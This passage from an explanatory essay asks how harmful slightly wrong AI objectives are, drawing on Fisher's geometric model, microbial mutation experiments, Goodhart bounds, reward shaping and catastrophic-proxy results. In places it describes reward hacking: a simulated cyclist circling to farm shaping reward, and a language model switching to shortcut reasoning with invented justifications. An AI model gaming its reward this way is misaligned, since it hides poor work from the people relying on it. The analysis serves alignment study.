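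No real organism with 100 relevant traits could live that far from the optimum, since even at d = 10 its fitness would be about 2 × 10⁻²² of the maximum. With four traits, the average effect on fitness turns positive beyond d = 2, where fitness is still about 14% of the maximum. For an AI's objective, the average effect of a random change depends on the curvature of true utility. If all the worst outcomes are about equally bad, true utility flattens out near the bottom, and a random change to a terrible objective can raise utility more than it can lower it.

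### Tests in viruses, bacteria and yeast

Testing the model requires organisms at different distances from their optimum. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, produced them by growing φX174, a virus that infects bacteria, in populations of different sizes. At each transfer to fresh bacteria, they started the next round with a set number of randomly chosen virus colonies. With only three or ten colonies, mutations survive or disappear largely by chance, and harmful ones build up.

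All six of the small populations with a well-adapted ancestor lost fitness over 90 transfers. Of the four with poorly adapted ancestors, one gained fitness, two hardly changed and one declined slightly. The populations' fitness was converging on a low, stable level instead of declining towards extinction. Either harmful mutations were becoming more damaging, which would make selection better at removing them, or more of the new mutations were beneficial.

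The team measured the fitness of 50 parents and 50 randomly chosen offspring from each of six populations, three well adapted and three poorly adapted. Fitness differed about 300-fold between the two groups. The estimated share of beneficial mutations was zero in all three well-adapted populations and 16% across the poorly adapted ones. A separate calculation of the share needed to keep fitness steady in the smallest populations gave about 18%.

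The rise from zero to 16% is what Fisher's model predicts. The model also predicts that effects vary more farther from the optimum. The average size of an effect, helpful or harmful, was 0.40 in the poorly adapted populations and 0.29 in the well-adapted ones, but this difference was well within the statistical noise. Taken at face value, these numbers imply almost the same average loss in both groups: about 0.27 in the poorly adapted populations, from 0.40 × (0.84 − 0.16), and 0.29 in the well-adapted ones. That would match the constant average of the quadratic version, but the support is weak because the analysis assumed that helpful and harmful effects follow the same distribution, and it missed lethal mutations.

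*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* studied the opposite process, in which bacteria became better adapted. It used *E. coli* from an experiment in which 12 populations have grown in the same low-sugar medium for decades. The researchers inserted pieces of DNA throughout the genomes of the ancestors and their descendants, usually disabling whichever gene the piece landed in, and then let the mutants compete. The share of insertions with a clear benefit (a selection coefficient above 0.03) fell from 0.9% in the ancestors to 0.5% after 50,000 generations.

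A finer test divided each gene into five segments, so it could detect subtler effects. It showed that much of the decline came early. These results come from one population.

| Generation | Gain in fitness since the start | Beneficial insertions | Harmful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| 2,000 | about 25% | 4.3% | 21.0% |
| 15,000 | about 50% | 3.2% | 19.6% |

A second population, which had acquired different mutations, gave very similar results. The fall in beneficial insertions fits Fisher's model, since the bacteria were getting closer to their optimum. The average effect of an insertion showed no consistent trend over 50,000 generations, which also fits the model.

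The harmful share fits the model less well. In the simplest version of the model, every mutation either helps or harms, so a fall in one share means a rise in the other. In the bacteria, however, more than 70% of insertions had no measurable effect. Of the insertions that helped the ancestor, only 6% still helped after 2,000 generations, while 77% had become neutral and 17% harmful. The researchers' explanation is that several of the beneficial insertions shut down the same cellular process, so once one mutation has done that, the others give no further benefit.

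The share of mutations that helped stayed within the model's limit of one half in *E. coli* and φX174, but sometimes exceeded it in yeast. Ardell, Martsul and colleagues (2024), in *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis*, put about 100 insertion mutations into each of 42 strains, bred from a vineyard yeast and a laboratory yeast, and measured growth at six combinations of temperature and acidity. The share of beneficial mutations ranged from 0% to 63% depending on the strain and conditions, and was generally higher in slower-growing strains. Of 94 mutations tested, 88 were beneficial in at least one case, and 85 of those were harmful in another.

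The average effect didn't follow the quadratic model either. It fell steadily as a strain's growth rate rose, and it was positive in the slowest growers. Li and colleagues report that such a decline is common. In slow-growing yeast, random mutations may therefore help more often than they harm, and help on average, so both versions of the asymmetry claim can be false.

Ardell and colleagues favour an explanation based on regression to the mean. If growth depends on very many interacting genes, a strain that grows unusually slowly or quickly has an unlucky or lucky combination of them. Almost any mutation will then bring its growth closer to average, which helps a slow strain and harms a fast one. In this theory, mutations tend to switch from helpful to harmful at about the average fitness of all possible genotypes, which could be far below the optimum. The team says it is not yet known whether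 this is the most accurate explanation.

It is unclear why the average effect changed with fitness in yeast but not in *E. coli*. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* discusses an earlier yeast study with a similar result and points to one difference that may matter. The yeast strains differed in fitness because they came from a cross between two distantly related parents, whereas the bacteria differed because they had been adapting to the medium used to test them.

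Even so, all three experiments support Fisher's main qualitative prediction, that beneficial mutations are more common in poorly adapted organisms. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* also supports it, in a study of bacteria whose protein-making machinery had defects of varying severity. Populations with the worst defects acquired about two mutations each in that machinery, while those with the mildest acquired none. Because selection had already acted on these populations, the counts reflect the size of the benefits as well as the number of beneficial mutations available.

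### When the assumptions fail

Fisher's model assumes that fitness has a single smooth peak. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, contrast this with the rugged landscape that Sewall Wright proposed in 1932, which has many peaks separated by valleys. The most rugged version, the house-of-cards model, assigns each genotype a fitness at random, independently of its neighbours. A genotype that is better than 99% of the others then has a 1% chance of improving with each mutation, no matter how small the mutation is.

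On a rugged landscape, a population can also get stuck on a low peak, where any one mutation harms it although much better genotypes exist elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues show that this can happen even when the traits themselves have only one smooth peak, because an organism can only combine the mutations available to it. Two mutations may each bring it closer to the optimum but overshoot when combined. The number of peaks among genotypes can grow exponentially with the number of available mutations. So if nearly every small change makes a system worse, that is evidence that the system is at a local peak, but the peak may be a low one.

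Real fitness landscapes are probably less rugged than the house-of-cards model. Tenaillon argues that many peaks of different heights would be hard to reconcile with most evolution experiments, in which separate populations reach similar fitness. The φX174 populations, for instance, reached similar fitness without acquiring the same mutations.

The model also assumes that each mutation affects every trait. A mutation that affects only 25 of 100 traits, shifting each by the same typical amount, produces a total step half as long. If the organism's shortfall is spread evenly over all its traits, then at d = 1 this narrower mutation helps about 31% of the time, compared with 16% for a mutation that affects all 100 traits with r = 0.2. The improvement comes entirely from the shorter step. If the narrower mutation moved each of its 25 traits twice as far, it would also help 16% of the time.

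The share of mutations that help also depends on how traits combine to determine fitness. *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*, by Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish, considers organisms whose fitness depends only on their worst trait. In a two-step chemical pathway with one very slow enzyme, for example, speeding up the other enzyme does almost nothing. If a mutation affects k of n traits chosen at random, it has only a k/n chance of affecting the worst one, and it can't help otherwise. With 100 traits and mutations that affect one at a time, at most 1% can be beneficial. Many of the rest are neutral, because a good trait can get somewhat worse without becoming the worst. This would explain the large neutral group in *E. coli* better than Fisher's original model does.

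Random changes to an AI's objective would have worse prospects if true utility depended on the worst-served component of human values. Improving any other component would then gain nothing, while neglecting any one of them could greatly reduce utility. Yudkowsky's examples, in which removing boredom or consciousness ruins an otherwise good future, have this structure.

Finally, the model assumes that mutations are equally likely in every direction, but some copying errors are far more common than others. Li and colleagues describe an experiment with *E. coli* strains engineered to make different kinds of copying error. Strains whose errors were mostly of kinds rare in ordinary *E. coli* had more beneficial mutations available. Strains that exaggerated the usual bias had up to ten times fewer, probably because the population had already used up most of the beneficial mutations that the usual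 errors produce.

### When the environment changes

A change of environment can suddenly make a well-adapted organism poorly adapted. *The fitness effect of mutations across environments* (Martin and Lenormand, 2015) models this by moving the optimum while the organism stays where it is. Suppose an organism has 100 traits and is at a distance of 0.2 from its optimum, with mutations of length 0.2. Practically none of its mutations help. If new conditions move the optimum to a distance of 1, 16% help, and at a distance of 10, 46% do. In the quadratic version, the average loss is the same at all three distances.

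Whether the same mutation helps in both environments depends on the angle between the directions from the organism to the two optima. A mutation that helps in one environment tends to help in the other if the optima lie in much the same direction, and to harm in the other if they lie in opposite directions. If the organism is exactly at its old optimum, every mutation that helps in the new environment would have been harmful in the old one.

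For example, *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compared selection on the flu virus with and without the antiviral drug oseltamivir. The largest estimated benefit of any mutation was 0.288 with the drug and 0.117 without it, and the average benefit was also higher with the drug. According to the paper, this suggests that the drug had moved the optimum further away. The model would predict larger benefits in that case, but they don't measure the distance directly.

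### How near its optimum does an AI's objective start?

Natural selection doesn't bring even a well-adapted population all the way to its optimum, because some harmful mutations spread by chance. Once these balance the beneficial ones, average log fitness falls short of its maximum by about n/(4N), according to a formula in Tenaillon, where n is the number of traits and N is the effective population size. With 100 traits and a population of 10 million, the shortfall is 0.0000025. With a population of 100, it is 0.25, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.7 from the optimum. Selection gets closer to the optimum when there is more of it for each trait that needs adjusting.

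The same consideration applies loosely to an AI company's training target, although the target has no population size. A few revisions, guided by evidence about only some of the many things that matter, would leave much of the target untuned. But developers, unlike natural selection, can reason about what they want, so a few good revisions may achieve a lot.

A question from bioethics helps to judge particular cases. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, ask when doctors could hope to improve on the human body, given that evolution has been much better than engineers at producing complex organisms. They say anyone proposing an enhancement should first answer what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They identify three kinds of good answer.

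One is that the tradeoffs have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. Many people today would willingly burn more calories for more mental energy, so an enhancement with that effect passes the test. A drug that reduces the need for sleep doesn't pass so easily, because sleep has other functions that scientists don't fully understand, and those may be why people still need so much of it.

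Another is that evolution selected for something other than what people want. Someone who cares about other things could improve even a body perfectly suited to surviving and reproducing. The paper compares this to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rainwater.

The third is that evolution couldn't have produced the change, even if it would have been useful. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) update the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, adding that people can start with a goal and work backwards to the steps required. They also advise caution with this answer, since evolution has often done with primitive means what modern technology can't.

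Neither chapter applies the challenge to AI objectives, but it is easy to do so. Suppose someone proposes a change to a training target. If developers wrote the target last month and never tried the change, that explains why the target doesn't already include it. The proposer needs a better explanation if developers have spent years refining the target using good evidence of how things turned out.

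Changed tradeoffs are a likely explanation for AI systems, because their uses change quickly. A rating scheme may have worked well for short answers that a person reads straight away. When developers use it to train agents that work unattended for hours, the best scheme is probably different, and the old one may be some distance from it. The third answer also applies. For example, human raters may have been unable to check long pieces of work, and new tools may let them.

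The difference between what was selected and what people want matters most, because selection brings a system close to the optimum only for the criterion used to select it. Suppose developers repeatedly revised a training target and kept each revision that raised user approval. Nearly every random change to the target might now lower approval. This would show that the target is near the optimum for approval, but it would not establish the asymmetry claim for true utility, because the target could still be far from that optimum. If it is, small random changes might improve true utility almost half the time.

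Even when an objective is bad, random changes are not a good way to improve it. The answers to the optimality challenge concern deliberate changes, chosen for their expected effects. In Fisher's model, a random change has a less than even chance of helping even far from the optimum, so a poor starting point makes harm less likely but still more likely than help. Random changes would be more likely to help than harm only in a landscape more like that of the slow-growing yeast.

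If human values are complex, however, random changes are less likely to help. Yudkowsky's argument supposes that these values have many separate components, which would mean a large n. At a distance of 1 from the optimum, a random step of 0.02 helps 46% of the time with 100 traits, but only 16% of the time with 10,000. An objective that is moderately wrong could therefore still be hard to improve by chance. No one has measured how many independent components human values have, or how far any training target is from its optimum in comparable units, so we can't use these figures to estimate the odds for a real system.

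The claim that random changes do harm on average depends less on the starting point. It requires only that true utility curves downwards, on balance, as the objective changes, even if the objective starts far from its optimum. In Fisher's model, that curvature comes from the assumed link between traits and fitness. An AI's objective affects outcomes through an optimiser, which can flatten the curve or make it drop sharply.

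## Slightly wrong objectives that cost little

An error in an AI's objective does harm only if it changes what the system chooses, whereas a mutation alters the organism directly. Suppose a system has to pick one of two plans, with true utilities of 10 and 9. If its objective wrongly scored them at 10 and 2, or at 1,000 and 999, a system that maximises its score would still pick the better plan. When an error does change the choice, the harm depends on how much worse the new choice is.

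### A limit on the loss

Let u be true utility and v the proxy that the system maximises, and suppose they differ by at most ε at every possible outcome. Call the outcome with the highest true utility a, and the one with the highest proxy score b. Then

u(b) ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because u and v never differ by more than ε, and the middle step holds because b has the highest proxy score. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true utility.

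The loss reaches the full 2ε only if the proxy underrates the best outcome and overrates a worse one, both by the maximum amount. When one option is clearly the best, small enough errors don't change the choice. For example, if two plans are worth 10 and 9, errors of less than 0.5 can't change which one is chosen. These errors are the closest counterpart of neutral mutations. Small errors often do change the choice when many options are nearly tied for the best, but the new choice is nearly as good.

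The system loses at most 2ε whether it compares ten options or a trillion, and however thoroughly it searches them. But an error is small only in relation to the gap between good and bad outcomes. In the clinic example, the objective overrated some useless plans by 1.3, more than the best plans were worth. With an ε that large, the system could lose everything and still be within the bound.

*Bounding Goodhart's Law*, an essay named after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it, points out that only some errors matter. The loss is at most

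[u(a) − v(a)] + [v(b) − u(b)],

which is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best outcome plus the amount by which it overrates the outcome it selects. If it badly underrates a poor option, nothing is lost, because the system wasn't going to choose that option anyway. The essay concludes that developers who lack information should lean towards scores that are too low.

The same reasoning works if a is what a competent person would have done, rather than the best possible outcome. If the proxy doesn't score the person's choice too low or the system's choice too high, the system does at least as well as the person. This condition is easier to check because developers can observe what people do but rarely know what would be best.

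### When the choice is a matter of degree

The 2ε bound covers the worst case, and the actual loss is often much smaller. Suppose a system divides a budget of 1 between two goods, spending x on one and y on the other, and true utility is 0.5 ln x + 0.5 ln y. With logarithms, each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. The system maximises an objective of the same form, but its weights, w and 1 − w, may be wrong. It spends w on the first good, so the correct weight of 0.5 leads to an even split.

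A weight of 0.6 loses 0.020, which is as bad as throwing away 2% of the budget and splitting the rest evenly. A weight of 0.9 loses 0.51, which is as bad as throwing away 40%. With a weight of 1, the system spends nothing on the second good, and the loss is unbounded because ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero.

The first of these losses is small because true utility is nearly flat around its peak. Let c be the curvature of true utility at the peak (the size of its second derivative) and g the slope there of the error, v − u. At a small distance t from the peak, true utility slopes back towards it at a rate of about ct. The proxy has its own peak where this slope and the error's slope cancel, at t = g/c, provided that the error is itself smooth and not sharply curved. The loss there is about

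½ct² = g²/(2c).

The loss is therefore proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. In the budget example, c is 4 and g is 4(w − 0.5), so the loss is about 2(w − 0.5)². This formula gives 0.02 for a weight of 0.6, which is almost exactly right. It gives 0.32 for a weight of 0.9, well below the true 0.51, because the curve gets steeper as one good runs out.

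A given error in the objective causes a larger loss when the peak is flatter, because the curvature is in the denominator. If c were 1 instead of 4, an error slope of 0.4 would move the choice by 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the loss would be 0.08 instead of 0.02. A flatter peak reduces the loss from a given mistake in the spending, but the same error in the objective also shifts the spending much further.

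The formula assumes an interior optimum, meaning that the best choice isn't at the edge of what is possible. If the best choice is at an edge and true utility is still rising there, a small enough smooth error in the objective doesn't change the choice.

The proxy with a weight of 0.6 is wrong by up to 0.22 for splits between 10:90 and 90:10. If those were the only splits available, the 2ε bound would allow a loss of up to 0.44, about 20 times the actual loss. The bound from *Bounding Goodhart's Law* is much closer, at 0.041, because the proxy gives the even split its true value and overestimates the value of the split it selects by that much.

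Complexity alone doesn't increase the loss. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important goods instead of two, and the objective overweights half of them by 20% and underweights the other half by 20%. The loss is still 0.020, the same as in the two-good case with a weight of 0.6. Human values could have many components, as Yudkowsky argues, without being fragile to weighting errors like these, though they would be fragile to an error that left a component out.

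### Random shifts in the weight

Now suppose that the weight shifts at random by 0.05, up or down with equal chance.

| Starting weight | Loss before the shift | Shifts that help | Average loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | half | 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | half | 0.58 |

Starting from 0.6, a shift down to 0.55 cuts the loss to 0.005, while a shift up to 0.65 raises it to 0.047. Random changes here are therefore as likely to help as to harm, but they increase the loss on average.

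As in Fisher's model, both shifts do harm if the starting weight is close enough to the optimum, in this case within 0.025. In the quadratic version of that model, the average damage is the same at every distance, but here it rises from 0.005 at the right weight to 0.073 at a weight of 0.9, because the true utility function curves more sharply when one good is scarce. On average, random changes do the most damage to the worst of these three objectives, even though half of the changes improve it.

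### Errors that repeat at every step

Many AI systems take a series of actions instead of choosing an outcome once. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward after each action and learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The system aims to maximise total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is below 1.

If the reward is wrong by at most ε at each step, the error in any policy's total is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives this as the most the best policy's value can change. By the same argument as before, a system that maximises the wrong reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99 and rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy can earn a total of at most 100, and an error of 0.01 per step reduces that total by at most 2. As γ approaches 1, this limit grows without bound, because even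 a tiny error can add up if it repeats for long enough.

Xu's main concern is that behaviour can change abruptly even when the value of the best policy barely changes. If two actions have scores of 1.00 and 0.99, swapping the scores makes a perfect maximiser switch completely from one action to the other. This does little harm if the actions are also nearly tied in true utility. But a language model rewarded only for correct final answers may score the same for sound reasoning as for a shortcut with an invented justification. A slight preference for shorter answers could then make it switch to the shortcut, which could do real harm because the original reward already failed to reflect a large difference in true utility between the two.

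Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards a system for keeping its choices partly random, removes these jumps. The Boltzmann optimiser behaves similarly. With k = 5 and two actions that start out equally likely, swapping the scores only changes the chance of choosing the first action from 51% to 49%. But the system sometimes takes the worse action even when its objective is right.

### Changes that leave behaviour alone

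Some changes to an objective, however large, have no effect on what a perfect optimiser does. Multiplying every outcome's score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every score, does not change the ranking of outcomes. With a weight of 0.6, the system spends 60% of the budget on the first good even if such a change raises its highest score from −0.67 to 1,000. Neth notes that decision theorists usually treat utility functions that differ only in these ways as equivalent.

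Rewards for individual steps need more care. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that has to move along a row of four positions and then into a goal. Each move between positions earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Without discounting, the direct route from the first position earns 97.

To help the system learn, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A forward move now scores 2 and a backward move still scores -1, so the system gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever without reaching the goal. Klassen notes that this happened in practice in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

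Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each move. Suppose the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. With no discounting, a forward move between positions gains 3 and a backward move loses 3, so a round trip costs 2, just as it did originally. Every route from the first position to the goal gains exactly 9 in total. The direct route rises from 97 to 106, and a route with one step back rises from 95 to 104, so the direct route is still better by 2. Ng and his coauthors proved that adding potential-based rewards never changes which policies are optimal.

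Neither bonus changes the reward for any single move by more than 3, yet one ruins the bicycle's behaviour and the other leaves the best route unchanged. So the size of a change in reward is a poor measure of how wrong the new objective is. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) build a better measure from the result that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, or a redistribution of reward among an action's possible results that keeps the action's average reward the same.

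STARC distances remove these differences before comparing two rewards. The paper proves that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and that a small worst-case loss requires a small distance. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments, one version of the distance had a correlation of 0.87 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. An objective that is slightly wrong by this measure can't be disastrous, so the dispute about fragility is about whether training produces objectives that are this close to the intended ones.

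### When the system isn't a perfect optimiser

Many other changes also have no effect on a perfect optimiser. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), the best policies stay the same under any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every situation. The rewards for inferior actions can change almost freely, as long as those actions remain inferior.

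An altered objective that keeps the same best policy can still harm a learner that sometimes misses that policy. Suppose three policies are worth 10, 9 and 0, and an altered objective scores them at 10, 0 and 9. A perfect optimiser picks the first policy under either objective. A learner that picks the highest-scoring policy 80% of the time, and the second highest otherwise, achieves an average true worth of 9.8 under the original objective and 8 under the altered one. Real algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the best policy, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their coauthors suggest that it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

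Rescaling an objective can lower true utility even when the plans stay in the same order. For the Boltzmann optimiser, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling k. The system favours high-scoring plans more strongly, so any flaw in the scores has more effect. In the clinic example, with k = 5 and the original flawed objective, doubling the scores lowers expected true utility from 0.86 to 0.60.

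Potential-based shaping can also affect a system that is still learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for a common family of learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. If those estimates are too low, the learner may take exponentially long to find the goal even once. Two learners whose rewards have the same optimal policy could therefore behave very differently if their developers stop training early.

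A difference between two reward functions can also start to matter when the environment changes, as a conditionally neutral mutation can. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. One reward function scores them 10 and 0, and another scores both 5, so the action averages 5 under each. If the first result becomes 90% likely, the averages become 9 and 5, and the two reward functions may recommend different actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their coauthors prove that a reward learned in one environment can be almost completely unconstrained in another where actions have different effects.

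### What the guarantees assume

The 2ε bound assumes that the system maximises the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that this assumption fails in every realistic setting, because limited models, limited data and imperfect training all leave a gap between the specified objective and what the trained system does. A small gap does little damage, because the loss is at most 2ε + η if the system's choice scores within η of the highest possible proxy score. But if training gives the system a different goal, ε has to measure the error in that goal, and an accurate training target no longer guarantees a small loss. The bound also assumes that the system correctly predicts the results of its actions.

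The most demanding assumption is that the error is small for every outcome the system could bring about. Developers can compare a proxy with human judgement only in the cases they examine, while the system may choose from far more outcomes. One commenter on *Bounding Goodhart's Law* considers uniform limits on error unrealistic and expects a few cases with very large errors, such as those where the system can fool the proxy entirely. If the error is small only on average, the 2ε bound doesn't apply.

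*But exactly how complex and fragile*, an essay sceptical of the fragility argument, argues informally that AI systems might learn human values accurately enough, much as they learn faces. It compares the classic thought experiments about omitted values to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A modern system that has learned from many examples would rarely make that mistake, and its imperfect idea of a face usually looks very much like a face. The comparison makes crude omissions seem less likely, but producing typical faces is a much easier test than searching all possible images for the one with the highest "face" score. A commenter objects that a maximiser would find and exploit bugs in its model of human morality.

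In the budget example, a proxy could pass every test its developers run and still fail. Suppose it is exactly right for every split between 10:90 and 90:10, the only ones that appeared in training, but scores any split at least as lopsided as 99:1 at 0. The even split has a true utility of −0.69, so the proxy ranks the extreme splits above everything else. A system that maximises the proxy will spend at least 99% of the budget on one good, and the loss will be at least 1.6, as bad as throwing away 80% of the budget.

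## Slightly wrong objectives that cost almost everything

An objective can look nearly right and still fall outside the 2ε bound. It might omit one of the many things people value, misjudge only a few rare outcomes, or contain errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. Researchers discuss all of these under Goodhart's law. The harm from such an error depends partly on whether the outcomes the objective overrates are bad.

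### When the objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes, and true utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for resources because a cost function also rises with each one and has to stay within a limit. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The system maximises a proxy that rises with some attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

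If the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value there. If one of them were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the state couldn't have been the one with the highest score.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

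Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 16. As it shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20, when all four are equal, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a true utility of about 14.1. Developers who watched only the early stages would think the proxy was working well.

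The paper's main theorem says that, under two conditions, maximising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility below any level you choose. The first condition is that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for any level of true utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which here means roughly that it doesn't stretch to infinity. Far enough in any direction, every state is either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns are a common reason for the second condition to hold.

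### Worse than the best, or worse than the start

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. His example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is x + y. A state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither feature is below zero. If the world starts with 2 of each, a system that maximises happiness alone ends with no beauty and about 4.25 happiness, so true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds, but maximising the proxy still does some good, because beauty can fall by only 2. If beauty could fall to −100, true utility would end at about −96.

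The compactness condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales x + y with an S-shaped function that maps every value into the range from 0 to 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the system still ends up with no beauty. But true utility now has a lower bound, so compactness fails and the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state that maximises true utility has at least one ignored feature above its lowest value. A system that maximises the proxy drives all the ignored features to their lowest values, so it can't reach such a state. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some ignored feature is above its lowest value today and every attainable state with that feature at its lowest is worse than today's world. Maximising the proxy then eventually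 leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

Neth also defines two losses that match these conditions. The ideal proxy loss is the highest attainable true utility minus the true utility that results from optimizing the proxy. The actual proxy loss is the true utility at the start minus the true utility that results from optimizing the proxy.

| Starting state | True utility at the start | After maximising happiness | Best attainable | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
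|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | 1.75 |

Minimal Balance holds in both rows, but Actual Balance holds only in the second, so the same incomplete objective slightly helps a poor world and damages a better one. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. This reasoning is convincing when the proxy ignores something as important as beauty or friendship, but less convincing when it ignores something people would gladly give up for a modest gain elsewhere.

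In both papers, the harm comes from competition between what the proxy measures and what it omits. If the best attainable state puts nothing into the omitted feature anyway, leaving it out does no harm. Many valuable things also improve together. A hospital that raises its survival rate will usually improve its patients' health in ways that the rate doesn't record. A weak system may be unable to raise the rate without bringing those other improvements, whereas a stronger one could find unusual ways to do so. An omission that does little harm today could therefore do much more as systems improve, even if nobody changes the objective.

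An objective can go wrong in a similar way even if it includes everything people value. Cross and colleagues consider proxies that rise with every valued attribute but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Maximising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. They prove that, when the set of attainable states is bounded, some proxy of this kind drives true utility down to a given level if and only if the frontier contains a state that bad. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but one possible weighting leads it to sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

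Neth's example shows roughly how wrong the weights have to be to cause a large loss. If the proxy gives beauty half its proper weight, the system maximises x + 0.5y, ends with 3.7 units of happiness and 2.7 of beauty, and loses only 0.17 of true utility. If the weight on beauty is 0.05, the system produces no beauty and loses 2.40, the same as if the proxy had left beauty out. No weighting can do worse in this example, because true utility is lowest at the ends of the frontier. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a proxy can drive true utility to the lowest level of any attainable state only if the set of possibilities is oddly shaped.

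### When the objective is wrong about a few outcomes

Cross and colleagues also study objectives that are accurate almost everywhere. Their results cover the Boltzmann optimiser and any other optimiser that changes nothing at zero power, never lowers the expected proxy score as power grows, and in the limit puts nearly all the probability on outcomes whose scores are arbitrarily close to the maximum. A proxy is catastrophic if every such optimiser, from every starting point, eventually reduces expected true utility to its minimum.

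In one of their examples, an AI controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Sending both trains straight ahead is best, with a true utility of 0.9. Turning only one train has a true utility of 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which one, and turning both causes a crash, with a true utility of 0. The AI's objective scores the first three settings correctly but gives the crash 1.0. The table shows the expected true utility for a Boltzmann optimiser with this objective.

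| Optimisation power k | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four settings equally likely at the start | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Crash has a 1 in 1,000 chance at the start | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

If the crash is initially as likely as any other outcome, more optimisation makes things worse immediately. If it is initially rare, the flawed objective works well over a wide range of optimisation and then fails almost completely. Tests at k = 10 would be reassuring, and accurate for a system with that much power.

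Cross and colleagues prove that one wrong score is enough whenever the number of outcomes is finite and none is perfect. Two switches have four settings, so one wrong score is an error rate of one in four. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and a test would have to rule out an error in every one of them.

Perfect outcomes offer some protection because scores in this model can't go above 1, so a perfect outcome that keeps its correct score still ties for first place. If 100 outcomes are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to give wrong scores to all of them and to at least one other outcome. With fewer errors, some optimisers could still choose the crash, but not all of them would.

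The result is stronger for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose developers can guarantee that, at randomly sampled states, an AI's objective rarely differs from true utility by more than some tolerance. A catastrophic proxy can still meet this guarantee, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. The proof (Theorem 5.1 in the paper) constructs one by trimming the extremes of the true utility function by less than the tolerance and adding a narrow spike at the worst state, where the score rises to 1. A matching dip to 0 elsewhere keeps the scores spanning the full range from 0 to 1. The spike is the only maximum, so every optimiser ends up at the worst state.

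In a world with many dimensions, the spike needn't be very narrow. Suppose the world has ten dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, and the spike has a radius of 0.1. It fills less than three ten-billionths of the space, so a billion uniformly random tests would probably miss it.

### Random errors and spikes

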